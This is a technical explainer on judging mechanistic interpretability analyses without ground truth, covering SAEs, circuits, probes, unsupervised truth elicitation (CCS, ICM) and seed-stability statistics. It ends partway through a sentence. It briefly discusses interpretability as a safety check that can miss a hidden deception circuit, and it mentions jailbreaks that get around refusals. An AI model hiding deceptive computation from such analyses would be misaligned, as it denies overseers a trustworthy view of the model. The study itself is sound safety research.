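# Judging analyses of neural networks by their internal consistency when no ground truth exists

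## What an analysis of a neural network claims, and why it is hard to check

A neural network is a program that computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit the training data, and the people who run the procedure usually do not know what computation the finished network carries out. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and its mechanistic branch does so by examining and altering what happens inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

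A description of a trained language model is hard to test because there is almost never a ground truth, an independently known right answer, to score it against. Researchers instead use consistency checks, which rely only on the analysis's own outputs, reruns of the analysis, or other analyses of the same network.

### One verb, sixteen layers

The correct verb is "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun is "cabinet" both times, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the plural wrong. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia-1b, a small open language model, handles such sentences. The fully trained model favoured the right verb in both members of 94.8% of the test pairs.

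The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, for each. The values that the network computes on its way from input to output are its activations; they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. The computation runs through 16 layers, and each layer has two parts. Eight attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Alongside them, a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, with 8,192 neurons reads the same incoming vectors and transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

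*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

This running sum is the residual stream. The final vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers added, so a researcher can ask what any one component contributed. In the example, the model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet", but the verb's grammatical number depends on "key", three tokens earlier. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the number has to reach "cabinet" through an attention head at some layer.

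### The kinds of analysis

The definitions here mostly follow a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on activations to predict a property of the input. To study verb agreement, the researcher would collect the activation vectors at "cabinet" from many sentences, label each vector by whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural, and test the probe on new sentences. Success shows that the vectors contain this information, though later layers may never use it.

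Feature attribution scores each input word by its influence on the output. The score can be computed, for instance, from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that word's vector changes. A sensible attribution for "is" would give "key" a high score and "cabinet" a low one. Feature attribution doesn't describe the computation between input and output.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a description. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock:

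*activation = sum of (strength × direction) over the active latents + a constant + error*

Each latent is one such direction with its activation strength, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. A latent might be active only on plural subjects. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a still smaller model, with 64 latents per activation dimension. The error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. A transcoder has the same sparse form but learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents describe what the MLP does to the vector, such as making "are" more likely when the input encodes "plural noun".

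Activation patching is an experiment in which the researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and replaces one internal activation with its value from a run on "The keys to the cabinet". The effect is the model's preference for "is" with the replacement minus its preference without it. Each replacement requires another run, so for thousands of latents researchers estimate the effects from gradients instead. Marks and colleagues found the simplest estimate accurate except in the earliest parts of the network, where it was too low, and they switched to one that needs more computation.

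A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. One way to compute it is to subtract the average activation on sentences with singular subjects from the average on sentences with plural subjects. If adding a multiple of this difference makes the model give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The key to the cabinet", the direction has some causal influence on the verb.

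A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The subject-verb agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues propose for Pythia-1b has 18 neurons and one attention head. At the subject, ten neurons process whether it is singular or plural. The head moves this information to the last token, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of the two verb forms. Swapping in the circuit's activations from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number moved the verb preference 83% of the way to that sentence's preference. Replacing the circuit's activations with average values removed 78% of the original preference.

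An attribution graph does something similar for one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, and its edges are estimates of how much each latent contributed to later ones and to the output. A graph for "The keys to the cabinet" might link a plural-noun latent at "keys" to a latent at "cabinet" that makes "are" a more likely next word. Researchers usually freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add corrections for the transcoder's errors. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain why attention went to "keys", which is a large part of what a researcher would want to know about this sentence.

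### What the right answer would look like

| Analysis | Ground truth it would need, for the verb |
| --- | --- |
| Probe | Whether later layers use the number in the form that the probe detects |
| Feature attribution | The real share of each word in the preference for "is", supposing there is one |
| Sparse autoencoder | The directions in which the network encodes information, and the strength of each at every token |
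| Transcoder | The steps by which the MLP turns its input into its output |
| Activation patching | Whether the component does this job in ordinary runs, and not only under the replacement |
| Steering vector | Whether the network normally encodes number along this direction |
| Circuit | Every component and connection that helps to produce the verb form |
| Attribution graph | The real contribution of each step on this prompt |

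Researchers can measure some related quantities exactly, but these measurements don't fill in the right-hand column. They can compute the patching effect for a given model, prompt and replacement, and score gradient estimates against it. They can also compute an SAE's error.

An analysis of a network has no ground truth to be checked against, because training produced the mechanism and nobody specified it. The way people do a task can't serve as the ground truth either, since a network may do it differently. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, where a person would probably have added and carried. Researchers understood the transformer's method only in retrospect.

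The same network can produce much the same behaviour with different internal arrangements, so behaviour does not show whether an analysis is correct either. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b through training and found that two heads in the last layer carried the number early on, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training.

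The 18-neuron circuit shows how much a careful analysis can establish without ground truth. Yao and colleagues added a few neurons by hand, pruned 21 candidates to 18, and say that the result is not the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number. Their 83% and 78% measure faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the network actually computes. These scores are good evidence that the circuit matters, but there is no list of the true components to check the 18 neurons against.

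Ground truth does exist when researchers build it into a model. *Pando* (2026) trained models on a known decision tree, so it could score an explanation by how well it predicted behaviour under that tree. Even then, researchers can be more certain of what the model computes than of how it computes it, because different internal mechanisms can implement the same tree.

### The same answer and the right answer

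An analysis is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if that answer is right. Barez and colleagues make this distinction in their scheme for evaluating interpretability methods. They treat stability, or how little a result changes when irrelevant factors change, as a separate dimension from attribution accuracy and causal validity.

Suppose an attribution method always gave the top score to the noun nearest the verb. For "The keys to the cabinet", it would return "cabinet" under every random seed, even if the model relied on "keys". Rerunning the method would not reveal the error, because every run would repeat it. Disagreement between runs is more informative, because if two runs attribute the same behaviour to incompatible mechanisms, at least one result is wrong or incomplete. How much a repeated result should raise confidence depends on how often a wrong analysis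 would also repeat.

A plausible explanation doesn't prove that an analysis is valid either. Marks and colleagues labelled an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause and found a sensible algorithm in it, with one pathway that detects the subject's number and another that moves it to the end of the clause. But the circuit's faithfulness score was 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone preserves all of the model's performance and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component set to its average.

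### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis found emotion-related activity in the brain of a dead fish, and it collects similar embarrassments from neural networks with random weights. Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher fixes a range of questions about the network ("what happens to the verb if I overwrite this head?"), a class of admissible explanations (say, all circuits), and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation *e* is then

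*L(e) = average, over the questions, of the error between the network's answer and the answer that e predicts*

and the best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. An analysis can go wrong in four ways.

Estimation error comes from finite data, arbitrary settings and chance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard example. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents stay the same when only the random seed changes. Frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a good deal.

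Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. Barez and colleagues describe an 18-layer model in which researchers replaced the MLP outputs with reconstructions from a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose latents can write to several later layers. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. That looks like misspecification, but a larger transcoder might do better, and one poor fit cannot show that every admissible explanation fits badly.

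Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of small networks that learned group operations (a family of abstract multiplication rules), each of which looked well supported when it appeared. Researchers first explained the networks through representation theory in 2023. In 2024 a second team called that account incomplete and offered one based on cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. In 2025 a third team found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader framework.

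*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two sources. Probes, attributions and SAEs suffer mainly from underspecification, where many models fit the same observations. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations. Patching and circuit discovery suffer mainly from overdetermination, where any one of several mechanisms is enough to produce the behaviour. If either of two heads could supply the subject's number alone, a circuit containing just one of them would pass a test of sufficiency, whichever head it contained. The remedy is a richer set of interventions. Better uncertainty estimates do not help with either problem. Non-identifiability is also harder to diagnose than the definitions suggest, since two seeds may give different results because of noise or because the data never favoured one answer.

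The last failure is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims. The standard example is treating a probe's ability to decode number as evidence that the model computes with it. Geng (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a less obvious mismatch in how circuits are scored. The usual faithfulness test replaces the signals outside a circuit, which also changes the conditions under which the circuit operates. Geng compared pairs of equally large circuits and found that, in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the test gave the higher score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent misrankings selected for the purpose. A faithfulness score can therefore partly measure how well a circuit tolerates the test.

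### Five checks

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability, if held to strict standards, could count as a way to evaluate models, including by detecting faulty reasoning behind correct outputs. If developers judge safety this way, a wrong analysis does direct harm. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports "no deception circuit", but the circuit is in the other 70%.

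Without ground truth, a researcher can still put five questions to an analysis.

1. Does the answer survive new seeds, new data and new settings? Repetition is the direct test for estimation error.
2. Would the method have found the same thing where there was nothing to find? The researcher runs it on a null baseline, a system built to lack the structure in question. This exposes many mismatches between measurement and claim.
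3. Do the sparsity and error figures make sense from layer to layer? An L0 or an error that jumps at one layer may point to misspecification, or to a plain fault in training.
4. Do other methods, with other assumptions, agree? Agreement counts for less when the methods have a shared error, a mistake in common that lets them agree without being right.
5. Does an intervention that worked on the original prompts also work on new prompts, other kinds of text or another model? Explanations that fit the old data equally well can make different predictions about new data, so this is the check with the best chance of separating them.

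## How much a passed or failed check should change belief

A check is informative to the extent that right and wrong analyses pass it at different rates. In an invented example, a researcher has 200 analyses, half of them right and half wrong, and reruns each with a new random seed. Of the 100 right analyses, 95 pass by giving the same answer again, and so do 80 of the 100 wrong ones. So 95 of the 175 analyses that pass are right (54%), as are 5 of the 25 that fail (20%). A pass raises belief in an analysis from 50% to 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%.

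Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

*P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) × P(right) / P(pass)*

The same equation holds with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing the first by the second cancels *P(pass)* and leaves

*odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)*

where the odds are the probability that the analysis is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the outcome is if the analysis is right than if it is wrong. For the rerun it is 0.95 / 0.80, about 1.19, so even odds become 1.19 to 1, or 54%. For a failure the ratio is 0.05 / 0.20, which turns even odds into 1 to 4, or 20%.

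The table varies only the share of wrong analyses that pass. The pass rate for correct analyses stays at 95%, and the starting belief stays at 50%.

| Wrong analyses that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

An easy check, one that most wrong analyses pass, is therefore useful mainly for rejecting analyses. It rejects few, but most of those are wrong. This holds only if right analyses rarely fail. If only 80% of right analyses passed in the top row, a pass and a failure would each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the check would be useless. This is a concern for sparse autoencoders, because a latent that disappears when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed may still correspond to something in the network.

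The starting belief matters too. A researcher who gives an analysis a 10% chance of being right, perhaps because it is one of many candidates, should raise that only to 35% after it passes the check that 20% of wrong analyses pass.

Trying several versions of an analysis makes a hard check easy to pass. If each of ten wrong versions has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Training an analysis to pass the check makes passing even easier. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a pair of networks in which one puts an activation into words and the other rebuilds the activation from those words. The check is how well the rebuilt activation matches the original. On synthetic data with known content, every run passed, but details that the activation only partly encoded were stated correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. In all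 five runs of standard training, the two networks also developed private codes, which were false wording that the second network relied on to rebuild the activation.

### Three passes

Suppose an analysis passes three checks, and 95% of right analyses and 20% of wrong ones pass each check. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If the results are independent among right analyses and also among wrong ones, the ratios multiply to 4.75³, or about 107, which raises belief that the analysis is right from 50% to 99%.

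Now suppose that all the wrong analyses that pass a check share one error, and that this error gets them through all three checks. Then 20% of wrong analyses still pass all three. The combined likelihood ratio is at most 0.95 / 0.20, the same as for one check, and belief rises no higher than 83%. Belief reaches only 81% if right analyses fail the three checks independently, because then only 86% of them pass all three.

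Most real cases probably lie somewhere between. Even so, there is a simple ceiling. If a share *s* of wrong analyses has an error that no check in the set can detect, then at least *s* of them pass everything, and

*combined likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / s*

With *s* at 10%, no number of such checks can raise a starting belief of 50% above 91%. A researcher then learns more from one check that would catch the error than from five more that would miss it. Later sections address the empirical questions of how far two methods can share an error and how often wrong analyses pass particular checks.

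### Coherence as a test of truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an attempt to find what a language model treats as true without giving it any labelled answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They record the model's activations on both versions and subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions and of all the "No" versions, so that the answer word itself is less conspicuous. Then they train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Write *p⁺* for the probability it assigns to the "Yes" version and *p⁻* for the "No" version. The probe minimises the average over all questions of

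*loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement, and the second term penalises this.

Burns and colleagues expected truth to have this structure and few other features of a language model to share it. In terms of the arithmetic above, they expected wrong directions to pass rarely. The results looked promising. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and calibrating their answers, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS stayed above 80%.

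Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the bet has no basis in the loss itself. Take any feature *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by *p⁺ = h* and *p⁻ = 1 − h*. The first term of the loss becomes

*[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0*

and the second becomes *[min(h, 1 − h)]²*, which is also 0, because either *h* or *1 − h* is 0. A probe for even numbers of letters is thus perfectly coherent, and its loss is as low as a loss can be.

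Real probes output values strictly between 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers them. They take any probe and any set of yes-no answers, and on the questions where the two disagree, they replace *p⁺* with *1 − p⁺* and *p⁻* with *1 − p⁻*. The first term of the loss changes from (*p⁺ + p⁻ − 1*)² to (*1 − p⁺ − p⁻*)², which is the same number. The second term also stays the same, once it is corrected to reward confidence near 1 as well as near 0. The new probe therefore gives the chosen answers with exactly the same loss as the original. For a probe that tracks truth and a probe altered in this way, the likelihood ratio of the loss is 1.

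These theorems show that the loss excludes incoherent nonsense but not coherent nonsense. They don't show that a linear probe could express coherent nonsense or that training would find it. Training might still lead probes to truth for some other reason, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what the probes learn. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of movie-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods had classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy now fell to chance. Many CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, depending on the random seed. In a more realistic version, each prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

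Farquhar and colleagues point out, however, that the probe could be detecting only whether Alice's word and the final answer word match. Their larger worry is that a capable model represents the beliefs of many people and groups, because that helps it predict what they write. Such beliefs are roughly coherent too, so further coherence requirements might not exclude them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, so that a distracting feature stands out less.

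### Labels that predict one another

The main successor to CCS adds a different kind of coherence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. Each label's score is the log of the probability that the model gives it after reading all the other labelled examples. The whole set scores

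*U = α × (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of logical contradictions)*

where *α* sets the balance, and a contradiction would be, say, marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, keeps every change that raises *U*, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it. Finally the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

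Wen and colleagues compared the results with CCS and with training on correct or human labels. For CCS they reported the best layer.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better assistant reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

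"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Labels based on the number of letters in a question can pass CCS's consistency check, but a language model shown a few dozen examples would be unlikely to guess the rule, so fewer wrong labellings pass when labels must predict one another. Giving every example the same label still passes, because each label is then easy to predict from the others. On Alpaca, the search nearly always produced this result when the researchers removed the penalty for contradictions. They also built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the model's notion of a good poem favored mentioning the sun.

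Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer the best theoretical defence of this approach. They define coherence as the log of the joint probability of all the answers, where the joint probability is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that, when a few labelled examples are available, favouring coherent answers maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy if the probabilities come from the best available approximation to the process that generates the right answers. A pretrained model is the natural candidate for that approximation. On this account, the supervision comes from the text on which the model was trained, and coherence is a way to extract it. This explains the good results but also limits them, because coherence favours the truth only where pretraining has already made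 it easier to predict than the alternatives.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, doubt that mutual predictability explains ICM's results. Fine-tuning on the model's own direct answers, after removing contradictions, nearly matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Without correct labels, a researcher would not have known when to stop. They also found that the contradiction rule for TruthfulQA hardly tests consistency, because it relies on the correct labels. It makes two replies to a question take the same label whenever their true labels match, even if the replies contradict each other, so one obviously false reply can reveal the labels of the rest.

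Benchmarks may overstate how well all of these methods work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several relatives, including a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, on data with a conspicuous feature other than truth. Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, reduced most methods' performance by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution reduced it by less than 2 points for most methods, presumably because grammar is less salient to the model than agreement. On political statements, nearly every method followed political leaning more closely than truth, even though the prompt asked about factual correctness. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on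 maths. The coherence score alone would not reveal any of these problems, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed until they do serious harm.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

The CCS loss is too permissive. Standard tests of circuits are much stricter because they intervene on the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether only one explanation passes these tests, using networks small enough to try every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.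 The two have different intermediate steps, so an explanation should specify which one the network uses.

The researchers first worked from the network to the algorithm. They ran every possible subset of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activation. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

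Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could carry each intermediate step. To test a placement, they swapped the value of a step between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. A placement passed only if the outputs agreed every time. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements. Since every explanation had a perfect score, the tests gave no reason to prefer any of them. If a researcher had begun by thinking that exactly one of the 45,543 explanations was right, and that all were equally likely, each would still have a probability of about 0.002% after passing.

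The raw count probably exaggerates the number of interesting rivals, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. But Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations when they trained many more networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first route rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but not to one. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and it is hard to see why having one fewer neuron should make an explanation true.

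This may also apply to language models, where nobody can try every candidate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same task behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output, much as a large handful of coins contains different subsets of almost equal value. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that researchers often encounter them.

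The experimental results are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input data for Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function, which is a fairly harmless kind of non-uniqueness. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not interchangeable. The two findings are compatible because one comes from changing the data and the other from changing the method, but the second is much more worrying. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the toy results may be too pessimistic for some behaviours.

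### Explanations that only predict and control

An explanation may not need to be the only one if it predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where researchers use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes this pragmatic view.

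There is a short formal argument in its favour. Let *o* be everything that a researcher observes and *z* the hidden mechanism. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) writes the probability of both together as

*p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)*

where *q* is the account of which mechanism lies behind each observation. Whatever *q* is, its probabilities add up to 1 over the possible mechanisms, so summing over *z* always returns the same *p(o)*. Two researchers can therefore disagree completely about the mechanism and make identical, correct forecasts. The pragmatic view also has a practical advantage, in that forecasts come true or fail, so there is something to score an explanation against.

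Someone who gives up the claim about how the network works can no longer report that a model reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning, because sound and faulty reasoning may predict the same answer. Yet *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes such reports as one use of interpretability.

A record of good predictions also does not guarantee good predictions in new situations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence can at most narrow the possible explanations to a class that agree on every test performed so far. If changing some activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, the experiment supports that claim for the tested prompts. It does not show that the change will work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal), because explanations that agree on the tested prompts may disagree about the new ones.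 A pragmatist can fairly answer that one should then test on new prompts, but the prompts that matter most for a safety claim are often ones nobody has thought of.

An analysis can also predict a model's behaviour correctly without showing how to control it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, a model could succeed either by counting whether there were equally many opening and closing parentheses or by checking that they were properly nested. New strings such as ")(" separate the two rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting violations on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones, so the heads were good predictors. But disabling the heads showed that some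 kinds had been suppressing the nesting rule. Strengthening those heads to make a model follow the rule more often could therefore have had the opposite effect.

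## Repeating the analysis with new seeds, data and settings

The simplest consistency check is to repeat the analysis with something changed and see whether the result stays the same. It takes four steps.

1. Choose what to vary and hold everything else fixed. For an SAE, this is usually the random seed that sets the starting weights. For a circuit, the researcher can draw new prompts of the same kind, reword them, or change a setting on which competent researchers differ, such as how to average scores over prompts.
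2. Rerun the whole pipeline. Anything carried over from the first run, such as stored activations, cannot vary, so it makes the runs look more alike than they should.
3. Match the parts of one result to the parts of the other.
4. Report how well they agree, along with the agreement that chance alone would produce.

Researchers can easily assume that something varied when it did not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a case involving Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from Google DeepMind. Another team had matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers, but every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably made the latents easier to match.

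### Matching latents

An SAE's latents have no fixed order. Latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,406 in the next, so a researcher has to pair them up before comparing them. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular:

*cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)*

In an invented example, two latents from run A and two from run B have these cosines:

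| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for an average of only 0.50. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.825. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one-to-one pairing without trying them all. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the resulting average the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two runs with *n* latents each,

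*PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(a, b)| over one-to-one pairings*

The absolute value lets a reversed direction count as a match. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs.

Other researchers count the latents whose match exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both an average and a count. It also reports a stricter count that uses both a latent's decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder vector, which determines when it is active. The pairing rule seems to matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues let several latents match the same neighbour and got nearly the same matches as with one-to-one pairing.

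Two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions rarely reach a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, by chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a single random rotation to all of one run's directions. This preserves the angles among them but destroys any relation to the other run, and no latent then reached 0.7. In the original runs, the matched latents were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best candidates.

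### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this strict definition, the two runs shared 42% of latents for a layer of Pythia-160M and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B.

| Study | Model | Latents | Measure | Result |
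| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Shared by two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | Shared by two runs | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,000 | Present in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,000 | Present in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,000 | PW-MCC | 0.80 |

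Song and colleagues present their PW-MCC of 0.80 as evidence that suitable design and training can make SAEs consistent. This score is an average cosine similarity and doesn't mean that 80% of latents reappeared. The researchers also chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is better evidence of what is attainable than of what is typical.

The number of latents explains some of the differences, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider SAEs. The number of active latents also matters. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents at each token, so its L0 is fixed at *k*. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable when *k* was 64, 56% when it was 128 and only 3% when it was 256. Longer training generally makes latents more stable, but Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens and still found that about 8% of latents almost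 never reappeared.

Findings differ on which kind of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues got their best scores from TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design, which penalises activity instead of fixing *k*. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs very stable, with 0.3% of latents almost never reappearing, against 9.8% for a TopK SAE of similar L0. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% against 89% for the TopK SAE. A researcher who chose SAEs by stability alone could therefore get a worse description of the network.

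Some unstable latents are interpretable. In one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, a latent responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.91 out of 1). Its closest counterpart in the other run responded mostly to punctuation and short connecting words. Even with nine runs, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the others. Discarding every latent that doesn't recur would therefore lose some interpretable ones, especially rare ones. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between runs for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

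Because retraining takes a lot of compute, Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run, using six statistics for each latent. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their classifier ranked the two correctly 87% of the time. Crowding was the best single predictor. Latents with close neighbours in the same SAE were more likely to reappear in other runs. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction.

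### Agreement and recovery on synthetic data

Song and colleagues tested whether PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs, tracks how well SAEs recover known directions. They generated data points by adding three of 16 directions, each scaled by a random strength. TopK SAEs with 16 latents recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. For both designs, PW-MCC rose and fell with recovery during training and ended at a value similar to the recovery score.

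A theorem about sparse codes helps to explain the TopK result. Suppose that two sets of *n* directions both reconstruct the data perfectly, using *k* directions at a time, and that neither set can produce the same vector from two different combinations of *k* directions. Given suitable data, the two sets must then be identical apart from order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a particular collection of

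*k × (number of ways to choose k directions from n)²*

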